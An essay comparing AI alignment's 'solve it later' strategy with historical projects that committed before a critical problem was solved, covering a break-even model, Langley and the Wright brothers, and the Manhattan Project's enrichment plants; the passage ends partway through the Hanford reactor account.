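# Projects That Began Before a Critical Problem Was Solved, and What Their Record Implies for AI Alignment

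## What it means to start before a critical problem is solved

Some large engineering and scientific projects begin before anyone can do one critical part of the work. Their leaders spend money and build factories or vehicles, expecting someone to solve the missing part before it delays the rest or harms anyone. Aviation, nuclear fission, spaceflight and fusion have all had such projects. AI developers now have a similar expectation about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when the system is too capable for them to check. They build more capable systems every year and expect to work out later how to align the most capable ones. This report examines how earlier projects of this kind turned out and how much we can infer from them about AI alignment.

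### Commitment and the deferred-solution bet

A critical subproblem is one that must be solved for a project to work safely. A project is committed once stopping would mean losing large sums of money, missing a deadline or endangering the public. It makes a deferred-solution bet when it commits with a critical subproblem still open, expecting to solve it in time. A government makes this bet when it orders a factory before the laboratory has solved a problem the factory depends on, but a laboratory that spends twenty years and a modest budget on a hard problem does not, because it can still stop without such losses.

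In a deferred-solution bet, at least one part of the project requires something nobody yet knows how to do, and more money may not solve the problem. Uncertainty about cost alone does not make a project such a bet, since nearly every big project starts with some. The builder of a suspension bridge of familiar design may misjudge the price by half and still know how to build it.

It can be hard to tell whether a project is starting before a critical problem is solved. The National Academies' *Readiness to Proceed for First-of-a-Kind Projects*, a review of projects at the US Department of Energy, includes among its hard cases systems built entirely from commercial components that nobody has ever combined. Combining them may be an unsolved problem or just expensive assembly, and it may be impossible to tell which on the day of commitment. That day can also be hard to identify. The review found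 that senior managers who could either wait for the technical uncertainties to clear or build while the technology is still in development "will often opt for the faster approach", and once local jobs and politics depend on a project, it becomes hard to stop whatever the technical difficulties. A project may therefore be committed well before its largest bills arrive.

### Four questions to ask of each case

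The bets differ in ways that matter more than their size or their date. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

1. Was the problem blocking or non-blocking? A blocking problem stops the project from working at all, so nobody can proceed without noticing it. An aircraft that cannot lift its own weight stays on the ground. A non-blocking problem, usually one of safety or clean-up, leaves the product usable, and people can postpone it for as long as the product earns its keep.
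2. Would failure be recoverable? It is if people notice the failure and remain able to correct it and try again, as when an engine blows up on a test stand. A fault that nobody detects is not recoverable in this sense, even if the damage starts small.
3. Was there a fallback? This means another way to reach the goal, or a safe way to stop, if the subproblem stays unsolved.
4. Did anyone know the underlying science? If so, the remaining work is design and testing, and engineers can put a rough figure on their chances. If not, the figure is close to a guess.

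A bet can end with the problem solved on time, solved late, avoided by changing the design, or never solved. Avoidance is easy to miscount as a solution because the project succeeds, but it succeeds because people were free to redesign, and those who predicted a solution were wrong. A late solution to a blocking problem delays the project and raises its cost, whereas a product can run without the solution to a non-blocking problem until one is found, and can sell well even if none ever is.

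A project's outcome is weak evidence about whether starting it was wise, because a project with a 90% chance of success will sometimes fail and a reckless one will sometimes succeed. We should judge the decision by what people knew, or could have found out, when they committed.

### When starting early beats waiting

A simple model gives that test some structure. Let p be the chance that a solution arrives in time. Let D be the gain from finishing sooner than a project that waited for the solution, C the money lost if the problem stays unsolved, and L the further harm done in that case. Compared with waiting, starting early is worth pD − (1 − p)(C + L) on average. That is positive when

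p > (C + L) / (D + C + L).

For weapons programmes, the Congressional Budget Office's *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988) suggests what goes into D. Overlapping development with production can put a weapon into service sooner, before an enemy's advances make it obsolete, and can lower overheads and keep a workforce together. L depends entirely on the technology, and for a cancelled aircraft it may be close to zero.

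Suppose C is 4, in whatever unit measures all three quantities. The table gives the chance of a solution above which starting early wins.

| Further harm L | Break-even chance if D = 10 | Break-even chance if D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 4% |
| 10 | 58% | 12% |
| 100 | 91% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% |

When only money is at stake and D is 10, a project that will probably fail can still be worth starting. When L is 1,000, the same project is worth starting only with a 99% chance of a solution. Somebody also has to know that the chance is that high. Engineers working on a problem whose science is unknown cannot distinguish a 99% chance from a 95% one, which would be too low to justify starting.

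The answers to the four questions affect these terms. A fallback lowers C, and often L. Recoverability lowers L and raises p, since a team that survives its failures gets more attempts. A blocking problem usually keeps L small, because a machine that does not run rarely hurts bystanders, but C can still be large.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study of malaria care in Burkina Faso. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H its harm. This is the same formula, with B in place of D and H in place of C + L. A treatment whose benefit is nine times its harm is worth giving whenever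 the probability of disease is above 10%. When Djulbegovic and colleagues gave case descriptions to 41 respondents, nearly all of them practising physicians, fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell. But a model that mixed calculation with intuition and regret matched their choices better than the formula did. The same is probably true of project managers, so the formula is more useful for judging their decisions than for describing how they make them.

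The model assumes that delay is the only downside of waiting, so the goal stays within reach, no rival gets there first, and nobody suffers for lack of the product in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) works through a case where this assumption is badly wrong. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People now alive would then have about 1,400 years left on average, compared with 40 without it. On those numbers, launching is better than never launching as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

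This is the break-even formula again, with 1,360 years of life as the gain and 40 as the loss, which gives 40/1,400, or about 3%. The result depends on two assumptions. The alternative to launching is never launching, so waiting forfeits the whole benefit, and only people now alive count, so the loss of all future generations adds nothing to L. Bostrom relaxes the first assumption in later versions, where safety improves with time. In those versions, it is still best to launch at once when the initial risk is low, but at higher risks it is best to wait, typically for less than ten years. He leaves the view that counts future generations for other work. On that view, L is far larger, and the threshold rises back towards certainty.

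### Several approaches at once

So far p has been fixed, but a project can raise it by trying several approaches at the same time. If each of n independent approaches has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With three approaches at 40% each, that chance is about 78%.

The economist Richard Nelson used Air Force procurement to make the case for doing this. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation memorandum, favoured parallel projects when the advance sought is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. His 1961 paper on parallel research and development added a worked example, which *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out in full. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is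 a 40% chance that it reveals a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, these fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, so the second prototype saves more than it costs. A third shortens the time to about 46 months but raises the total cost to roughly $91 million. If each month of delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes is the best number.

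In this example, the Air Force has a 78% chance of getting a good design. In the other 22% of cases it still gets an aircraft, though late and over budget, so failure is not a disaster. Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in turn and stopping at the first good one costs an expected $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, though it takes 65.7 months. This approach depends on each failure being recoverable, whereas parallel development does not if all the testing happens before anyone relies on the result.

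When each approach is unlikely to work, it makes sense to try many more of them. In one of Scherer's calculations, each approach has a 1% chance of success, and success is worth 25 times as much each year as one approach costs. If all the approaches run at once, the most profitable number is 108, and there is still a one-in-three chance that they all fail.

All of this arithmetic assumes that the approaches are independent. If three approaches at 40% always succeed or fail together, the chance that one works is still 40%, and the money for the other two is wasted. Most real cases fall between full independence and this extreme. Suppose there is an even chance that some shared obstacle, such as a property of matter that nobody has measured, defeats every approach, and that without it each approach would work 80% of the time. Each still has a 40% chance overall, but three together have just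 under a 50% chance, and adding more cannot raise it above 50%. In the table above, a project with D and L both at 10 needs 58%. Three independent approaches would exceed that (if they add little to C), but a single approach would not, and neither would three that share the obstacle.

People who choose approaches tend to create this correlation themselves. As Scherer observes, a single organisation running many trials may favour one broad technique throughout, which lowers its average return. The effect is larger for safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many alignment techniques share conditions under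 which they fail.

Parallel work also has a benefit that the formula for p leaves out. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) notes that it can give a manager better information for the eventual choice, as well as hedging against a bad result. The National Academies committee likewise advised keeping alternatives going as fallbacks until at least one technology has been shown to work.

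### Learning by starting

The best general argument for not waiting is that we may learn nothing by waiting. The MIT economist Robert Pindyck made this argument precise in *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), a working paper that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 1993. The paper separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the job will take, and it "can only be resolved by undertaking the project". Input cost uncertainty is about prices and regulations, which change whether or not anyone is building.

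In his example of the technical kind, the first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the project. Otherwise a second phase costing $4 is necessary. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of completing it is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = $3, so the project appears to lose 20 cents. But the firm can spend the first dollar and quit if the second phase turns out to be necessary. That plan has an expected value of −1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 40 cents. The cost of the second phase doesn't enter this calculation, so the answer would be the same if that phase cost $400, or if no amount of money could complete it because a critical subproblem had no solution.

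Uncertainty about input costs is instead a reason to wait. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 to build today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Building now earns 20 cents. Waiting, and building only if the cost falls, earns an average of 0.5 × ($3.20 − $2) = 60 cents.

Pindyck applied both ideas to American nuclear plants at the end of 1982, when the average plant had an expected cost of $1,435 per kilowatt of capacity. Without uncertainty, a plant was worth building at an expected cost of up to $1,550. Technical uncertainty raised that ceiling to between $1,609 and $1,881. When he added the other kind of uncertainty, most of it due to unpredictable changes in regulation, the ceiling fell below $1,300 even on his mildest assumption, so the average plant was no longer worth building. On his highest estimate of that uncertainty, it made sense to halt plants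 that were already 40% complete. Waiting was worth much more than what could be learned by starting. Pindyck thinks research programmes are likely to be an exception, because their technical uncertainty is much larger than the other kind.

This supports a deferred-solution bet less than it first appears to, because the argument assumes that quitting is cheap. If quitting after the first phase cost another $1 in penalties and layoffs, the 40-cent gain would become a 10-cent loss. Commitment, as defined above, is the point where quitting stops being cheap. So Pindyck's reasoning supports starting the work and paying for the first informative stage, but it gives much less support to passing the point of commitment before that stage has produced results. Some firms work this way. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found, for example, that leading companies hold back their largest allocations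 until they have validated a design for the simplest version of a product that customers would value. Engineering studies can provide some information for even less money, as can the pilot models that the National Academies committee recommended building before the full-scale plant.

The first stage must also be safe to run. Pindyck's firm risks a dollar to learn its costs, and his model includes no harm to anyone else. Bostrom expects a similar gain for AI, a "safety windfall" of rapid progress once researchers can study the real system in constrained conditions. For many of the settings in his model, this favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing before deployment. The plan works only if studying the system is much safer than deploying it and the people in charge would act on bad news. Bostrom says the value of safety tests depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able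 to act on the results.

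## Early aviation: Langley built the engine first, the Wrights solved control first

By 1901 a few inventors had built powered machines that could lift themselves off the ground, but nobody had kept one in the air under control. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to American engineers, Wilbur Wright (1901) sorted the remaining difficulties into three groups: making wings that would lift, making and applying enough power, and balancing and steering the machine in flight. He thought inventors had already made good progress on wings and power. Once somebody works out balancing and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

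His evidence was an 8,000-pound machine that had risen from the ground and then failed because nobody could balance or steer it. He probably meant Hiram Maxim's steam-powered biplane. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, a history of the Wright brothers, Maxim's machine rose several inches from its rails in July 1894, broke through the guard rails and crashed.

When Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, began work on a piloted aircraft in 1898, he had already flown unpiloted models. He thought the greatest obstacle to carrying a person was the lack of a light, powerful engine. He and the Wrights made their decisive attempts nine days apart in December 1903. They had worked on the problems in a different order, but they had also tested their machines very differently, and the testing may explain more of the result than the order does.

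### Why control was hard

An aircraft can rotate in three ways. Its nose can rise or fall (pitch), one wing can drop while the other rises (roll), and its nose can swing left or right (yaw). A pilot has to manage all three at once, and correcting one often disturbs another.

Pitch is difficult to control because lift does not always act at the same point on the wing. Air presses on the whole wing, but we can treat the pressure as a single force at one point, the centre of pressure. The aircraft balances when this point coincides with its centre of gravity. A gust that changes the angle between the wing and the oncoming air also moves the centre of pressure. On a curved wing in normal flight, a steeper angle moves it forward, so the lift pushes the nose up and makes the angle steeper still. Unless a tail or a pilot counteracts this, the wing soon stalls, meaning it meets the air too steeply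 to keep lifting properly.

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, dealt with this by hanging beneath his gliders and swinging his body to move the centre of gravity. Wright credited him with about 2,000 glides, but estimated they totalled only five hours in the air over five years. In August 1896 Lilienthal's glider stalled and fell fifty feet, and he died the next day. The Wrights concluded from his work that experimenters needed far more practice in the air and a stronger means of control than body weight, because gusts push harder on a larger wing while the pilot weighs the same.

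### Langley's engine and his enlarged model

On 6 May 1896 Langley launched a 25-pound steam-driven model from a houseboat on the Potomac River. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* describes a flight of about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds, ending in a gentle descent to the water. No engine-driven machine of that size had flown before. In late 1898 the War Department granted Langley $25,000 to build a version that could carry a man, and another $25,000 a year later.

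Langley took the engine problem into account when he accepted the money. He had refused to begin until he had a contract for a suitable petrol engine, and when his first builder proved unreliable he found another. The new contract called for a 12-horsepower engine weighing no more than 100 pounds, to be delivered by the end of February 1899. As a fallback, he could have fitted a steam engine to the same frame. But the builder could not make his engine run properly, so Langley's own team had to develop one. The aircraft was not ready until July 1903. By then the engine produced 52 horsepower, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodome*, more than twice what the 1898 plan required.

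Langley's aircraft, the Great Aerodrome, was a model enlarged about four times in each dimension. That multiplies the wing area by 16, but the weight by 64 if every part keeps its shape and material. Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator, told Air & Space Magazine that Langley "simply scaled up the smaller models" and did not grasp how the loads would grow. This is a little harsh, because Charles Manly, the engineer in charge, knew the rule about weight and redesigned many parts to keep the weight down. But Langley insisted on keeping the general layout of the models because nothing else had flown.

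Langley also kept the models' approach to control. The models had no pilot and relied on a springy tail to level them automatically. The full-size tail moved only up and down, and the rudder sat near the middle of the aircraft, where it had little effect. Signs of trouble appeared as early as the summer of 1899, when Manly flew the models again and several times saw one rear up by 15 degrees or more and slide backwards towards the water. Small changes to the tail spring or the position of the wings could decide whether a model flew.

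Langley knew he was putting off solving the problem of balance. He expected to need several launches to get it right, and he planned to use a dummy instead of a pilot and an engine too weak for real flight for the earliest ones. The engine's delay ended this plan. By 1903 the project had lost so much time that Manly offered to ride on the first launch, hoping that a pilot could correct small errors and save months of repairs.

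Langley did not know how much he was leaving unsolved about the strength of the wings. Manly could calculate how the structure would bear a steady weight, but he had no way to work out the loads in flight. To test the frame, the team supported it at its ends and had four men jump up and down in the middle. The frame passed, but this was weak evidence that a cloth-covered wing would hold its shape in a fast stream of air. Engineers now call this aeroelasticity, the study of how air loads bend a structure and how the bending changes the loads. The field did not yet exist, so Langley had no plan for this problem, though he had one for a late engine.

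On 7 October 1903 a catapult on top of the houseboat launched the Great Aerodrome with Manly aboard. The nose dropped at once, the tail control had no effect, and the machine plunged into the river. The team tried again on 8 December, at dusk, in gusty wind and with ice on the water, because Langley had decided he could not pay for a delay until spring. The War Department's money had run out nearly two years earlier. The tail and rear wings collapsed during the launch, and the machine fell on its back, trapping Manly underwater until he tore himself free. The Army refused to pay for more work. Langley had spent $73,000 in all, according to *Rebuilding a Reputation*, a history of the later dispute over his work.

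### Whether only the launcher failed

Langley blamed the launching gear for both crashes. He had good evidence for the October crash. His foreman found a metal guide on the launching car stretched out of shape, as if a post under the front wings had caught in it, and a photograph shows that post bent backwards. The Army's observer reported the same cause. The December crash is harder to explain. The foreman saw the tail dragging on the track before the machine left it, but nobody could say why it dragged.

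Even if the launcher was faulty, the wings may also have been too weak. *Rebuilding a Reputation* points out that the October photographs show the front wings twisted in a way that would drive the nose down, and that the only photograph from December shows the rear wings folded up. A snagged post could have pulled on the bracing wires and started the twisting, so both explanations may hold for October. A 1955 textbook on aeroelasticity suggested that the wings suffered torsional divergence, in which air pressure twists a wing and the twist increases the pressure until something breaks. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel and concluded that the loads at launch exceeded what the structure could support.

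In 1914 the Smithsonian tried to settle whether Langley's machine could have flown by having it rebuilt and flown. It gave the job to Glenn Curtiss, an aircraft maker who was fighting a patent suit from the Wrights and would benefit if someone else's aircraft could have flown first. Curtiss made more than thirty changes, many to strengthen the structure, although *Flight of Langley Aerodrome* quotes *Scientific American*'s report that the frame, engine, wings and controls were "just as Langley left them". Even with these changes, the machine rose only a few feet on its original engine and came down within about 150 feet. It made longer flights after Curtiss fitted an 80-horsepower engine. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* recounts that the Smithsonian nevertheless called it the first aircraft "capable of" flight. The Smithsonian did not retract the claim until 1942.

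These flights provided less evidence than either side wanted. The old engine produced only about 35 horsepower in 1914, so its poor showing does not prove that 52 horsepower would have been too little. The most informative trial came in 1915, when the crew replaced the strengthened support for the rear wings with something close to Langley's original post. *Making the Aerodrome Airworthy* reports that the rear wings collapsed, as they had in 1903. This time the machine took off from the water on floats, so the catapult could not have caused the collapse.

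Langley was therefore probably right that the launcher snagged in October, though he probably overestimated what a clean launch would have achieved. But poor control did not cause either crash, because the machine broke before a pilot could have steered it. Langley's biggest problem was that he first tested the wings, engine, launcher and pilot together when he had money for about two attempts.

### The Wrights' gliders

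Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, left the engine until last. Wilbur expected the motor industry to produce a light enough engine by the time he needed one, according to the National Park Service. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers complained of the waste in "mounting delicate and costly machinery on wings which no one knew how to manage".

In August 1899 Wilbur tested his ideas about control on a kite with five-foot wings. He could twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose, which gave him control of roll. A small movable surface controlled pitch. In 1900 the brothers built a glider large enough for a man and took it to Kitty Hawk, on the windy coast of North Carolina. They had hoped to practise for hours by flying it like a kite with a pilot aboard. It lifted much less than they had calculated, and they managed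 about two minutes of gliding, but the controls worked well.

In 1901 the Wrights returned with a bigger glider and discovered three problems in three weeks. The first was that it produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. The second was controlling pitch, because the centre of pressure on a curved wing moves forwards as the nose rises, and Wilbur believed it moved backwards. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, an engineer's reconstruction of their work, shows how this led him to raise the nose when he should have lowered it. He stalled twice on his first day, but both times the glider settled onto the sand undamaged. The third problem appeared when he tried to turn. The wing he twisted to a steeper angle also met more resistance, which dragged it back and swung the nose the wrong way.

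Wilbur gave his lecture a month after these trials, so his claim that men already knew how to build wings was poorly supported when he made it. Back in Dayton, the brothers stopped relying on the published figures and built a small wind tunnel. They measured nearly fifty wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. Lilienthal's measurements turned out to be quite good. Culick explains that the main error was in a standard figure for air pressure that everybody used to convert such measurements into pounds of lift.

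The Wrights' 1902 glider had better wings and a fixed vertical tail to stop the nose swinging the wrong way. The tail overcorrected, and several turns ended with a wingtip digging into the sand. Orville suggested making the tail movable, and Wilbur linked it to the wing-twisting control so the pilot had one fewer control to operate. In September and October they made nearly 1,000 glides, several longer than 600 feet.

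They added an engine and propellers the following year. On 14 December 1903 Wilbur pulled up too steeply, stalled after three and a half seconds and damaged the machine. Three days later Orville flew for 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet. After two slightly longer flights, Wilbur stayed up for 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. The brothers paid for everything themselves and described the early expense as "not great" and no more than they could afford for recreation (Wright and Wright).

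### What the Wrights left for later

The Wrights also started with problems unsolved. They had no engine until 1903. The motor manufacturers they wrote to could not supply what they wanted, so they built one in their own shop and had it running on a test block six weeks after starting the design. It gave 12 horsepower, though they had asked the manufacturers for only 8. Langley needed a far better engine for an aircraft of roughly the same weight, partly because his wings and propellers were less efficient. By working on the wings first, the Wrights had made the engine problem easier.

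The Wrights had expected to borrow propeller theory from shipbuilders, but shipbuilders had only rules of thumb, so the brothers spent months arguing over and working out their own theory. The resulting propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's. Cracked propeller shafts then delayed the first flight by several weeks. These problems all blocked powered flight, and the Wrights could work on them on the ground. If the engine or propellers had failed completely, the brothers would still have had a working glider and would have lost little money.

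Leaving stability unsolved was more dangerous, because the aircraft could fly without it. Culick found that the Wrights never wrote down the equations for an aircraft's rotation and never had a quantitative theory of stability. No one else building aircraft at the time did either. In modern terms, an aircraft is stable in pitch if its centre of gravity is ahead of a fixed place called the neutral point. When the nose rises, the wings and the small pitch-control surface together produce extra lift, δL, which acts at the neutral point. If the centre of gravity is a distance ℓ ahead of this point, the extra lift turns the nose back down with a moment of ℓ × δL, but if it is behind, the same lift pushes the nose further up.

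On the 1903 aircraft the centre of gravity was well behind the neutral point. Culick calculates that an uncorrected error in pitch doubled about every 0.6 seconds. At that rate an error of one degree would grow to 32 degrees in three seconds. To fix this with ballast alone, the Wrights would have had to load the front with nearly 40% of the aircraft's weight. They did not know any of this, and in 1904 they tried to reduce the pitching by moving the engine backwards. This made the pitching worse, and they moved the engine forward again after two flights.

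Turning caused trouble for longer. Wilbur flew a full circle in September 1904, but on some later flights the aircraft would not come out of a turn, and it hit the ground. He did not work out until September 1905 that the inner wing was stalling because it moved too slowly, and that the pilot should lower the nose to regain speed. By then the brothers had attempted about 150 take-offs and made only about 100 successful landings.

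The Wrights could learn from so many bad landings because they flew low, over sand or pasture, and put only themselves at risk. They were also lucky, since Lilienthal and his British follower Percy Pilcher learned by gliding too, and both died in crashes. The problem became more serious once the Wrights had customers, because their aircraft were harder to learn to fly than those with a tail at the back, which gradually gained a reputation for safety. The brothers added a rear tail in 1910 and removed the front surface within a year.

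### How far "hardest part first" explains the result

Langley thought that by building the engine first he was starting with the hardest part. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur's 1901 lecture, recalled that engineers had long seen the lack of a light motor as the great obstacle. Fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and by 1901 the figure was down to 10. Langley's ranking had been reasonable, but it was out of date by 1898. Maxim's crash and Lilienthal's death had already suggested that control was the harder problem, although Langley's own models, which flew without a pilot, seemed to suggest the opposite.

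The Wrights moved on before they had finished the hardest part, control. They learned enough about it for a skilled pilot to survive and correct mistakes, and left the theory to others. The French pioneer Louis Blériot got aircraft off the ground in a different order. He worked through eleven designs, largely by trial and error, and Culick judges that by 1908 Blériot had nearly everything except control in all three directions, which he learned from the Wrights.

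I put more weight on how early and cheaply each side found out that it was wrong. The Wrights were mistaken about lift, the centre of pressure and turning, and learned this from a glider in 1901. Langley was probably mistaken about his wings, but he had no chance to find out until his money was gone. The Wrights were also slower to commit. They gave up their bicycle business only after a powered machine had flown, whereas Langley had spent the Army's $50,000 before anyone had ridden in his machine.

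## The Manhattan Project: factories built before the bomb design worked

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had enough money to strip a half-built factory and equip it again, whereas Langley had money for about two attempts, both of which failed. The project committed to several methods before any of them worked at the scale required. It still exploded its first bomb on 16 July 1945, about two and a half years after President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale construction. It had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy.

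### Two routes to a bomb, and the decision to build early

An atomic bomb needs a material whose nuclei split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons as they split. With enough of the material in one place, called a critical mass, each split causes at least one more, and the chain reaction sustains itself. The bomb holds the material in pieces too small to sustain a chain reaction, then brings them together very quickly.

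Two materials were suitable for a bomb. One was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so separating them is slow and expensive. The other was plutonium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, but the project first had to build a reactor far more powerful than any in existence.

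In November 1941 a committee of scientists estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough would cost $50–100 million. By May 1942 the project's leaders were considering four ways of making bomb material. They could not tell which was best, so they recommended developing all four. In November they dropped one, the centrifuge, because its parts kept failing. They moved the other three towards full-scale construction and planned to skip pilot plants, the small working versions that manufacturers normally build first.

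The Americans were in a hurry because German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938, and they feared that Germany was ahead. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, told the reactor scientists that even wrong decisions were better than no decisions. On 1 December 1942 he instructed the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. The physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day, at a power of half a watt. DuPont had already warned that mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely.

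If Germany might otherwise get the bomb first, finishing early was so valuable that even a poor chance of success could justify the attempt. The leaders overestimated Germany's progress, and it was little nearer to a bomb in 1945 than at the start of the war. But the Allies did not establish this until 1944, so it does not count against the 1942 decision. By the middle of 1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and its planners were already thinking of Japan as the target.

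Groves noticed that committing money to the project changed how the scientists worked. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, he recalled that they came to feel an "oppressive weight" because "real money was being wagered on what they thought they could do".

### K-25: a plant without its barrier

The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium isotopes by gaseous diffusion. Operators turned the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pumped it against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 weigh 349 atomic mass units and those containing uranium-238 weigh 352. At the same temperature, the lighter molecules move faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043, so they pass through the holes slightly more often.

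Each pass therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43%. Going from 0.7% uranium-235 to 90% takes about 1,700 passes in theory, and more in practice. Most of the gas also has to be recycled many times. According to a calculation in the Smyth Report, the government's 1945 account of the project, the first stage may have to handle 100,000 times the volume of gas that finally comes out of the top (chapter *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive).

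The barrier needed millions of holes per square inch, each small enough for molecules to pass one by one. The gas is highly corrosive, and corrosion could block or widen the holes. The material also had to be strong enough to withstand the pumping and simple enough to manufacture in huge quantities. In November 1942 nickel was the leading candidate, but the project's leaders seriously doubted that anyone could make enough reliable nickel barrier before the war ended. The Columbia University team developing the method had not yet produced any uranium-235 with it.

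Groves went ahead anyway. The theory was well understood, and a review committee had just ranked gaseous diffusion above the other methods. Much of the plant could be built before anyone knew what the barrier would be. Work on its power station began in June 1943 and on the main building in September. Voices of the Manhattan Project's *K-25* records that the plant was one-third complete before anyone solved the barrier problem.

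The project also began a second factory, in Decatur, Illinois, to manufacture the barrier, using a nickel design from Columbia called Norris-Adler. Lauchlin Currie, an engineer who joined the work in 1943, told Voices of the Manhattan Project that they "had started to build a plant" for "a barrier that wouldn't work". That autumn Kellex, the company designing K-25, produced a better material by combining the Norris-Adler design with a method that used compressed nickel powder.

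Groves had to choose between a barrier that might never work and a change that might delay K-25. The chemist Harold Urey, who led the Columbia research, warned that abandoning the Norris-Adler barrier would prevent gaseous diffusion from producing enough uranium for a bomb. Groves switched barriers in January 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and workers stripped the half-built Decatur plant and re-equipped it. K-25 still lacked enough usable barrier that summer, and its operator did not have most of the faults under control until March 1945. The plant cost $500 million, at least five times the 1941 estimate for separating the uranium.

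### How other methods covered the gap

Groves had begun to rely less on K-25 before he changed the barrier. In late summer 1943 he dropped the upper part of the plant, which was the most troublesome. K-25 would now enrich uranium to about 50% and pass it to another Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, for further enrichment. In theory, this cut the number of passes from about 1,700 to about 1,200. Groves also doubled the planned size of Y-12.

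Y-12 used the electromagnetic method. Its machines sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply, and collected the lighter and heavier atoms in different places. The magnets needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. Skipping the pilot plant caused problems at Y-12. When the first line of machines started up in late 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the line down on 15 December. The first four lines did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

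Help then came from liquid thermal diffusion, a method the government's uranium committee had decided in 1940 was not worth pursuing. In this process, liquid uranium hexafluoride sits between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules gather near the hot wall and rise. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy, without support from Groves. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb-design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into Y-12.

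Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a larger version running beside the K-25 power station, which already had the steam it needed. The new plant, S-50, contained 2,142 columns, each 48 feet tall according to *The New World*, the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson that the Department of Energy (2013) put online.

By early 1945 engineers at Oak Ridge were using all three methods together. S-50 and K-25 enriched the uranium slightly, and Y-12 brought it up to weapon grade. None of the three was working well enough alone to make a bomb on schedule, but each could improve the material that went into the next. The formula for parallel approaches gives the chance that at least one works by itself, so it leaves out much of the benefit of combining them.

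Experts also ranked the enrichment methods poorly in advance. A British report in 1941 favoured gaseous diffusion and dismissed the rest. The review committee of 1942 also favoured gaseous diffusion, and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce a militarily useful amount. Yet Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, did the final enrichment of the uranium for the first bomb, while the barrier for gaseous diffusion came almost too late for the war. After the war the ranking reversed again. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* notes that gaseous diffusion was the only enrichment process in use during the Cold War.

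### Hanford's reactor and the missing neutrons

DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor* describes their design as resting on a very slender body of research, most of it barely a year old. DuPont had built a smaller reactor, X-10, at Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives the initial design power as 1,000 kilowatts for X-10 and 250,000 kilowatts for B, the first Hanford reactor.

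The B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944. Shortly after midnight it reached a higher power than any earlier reactor, though only a fraction of its design power. About three hours later the power began to fall, and eventually the chain reaction stopped. The reaction later restarted, climbed to its previous level and faded again.

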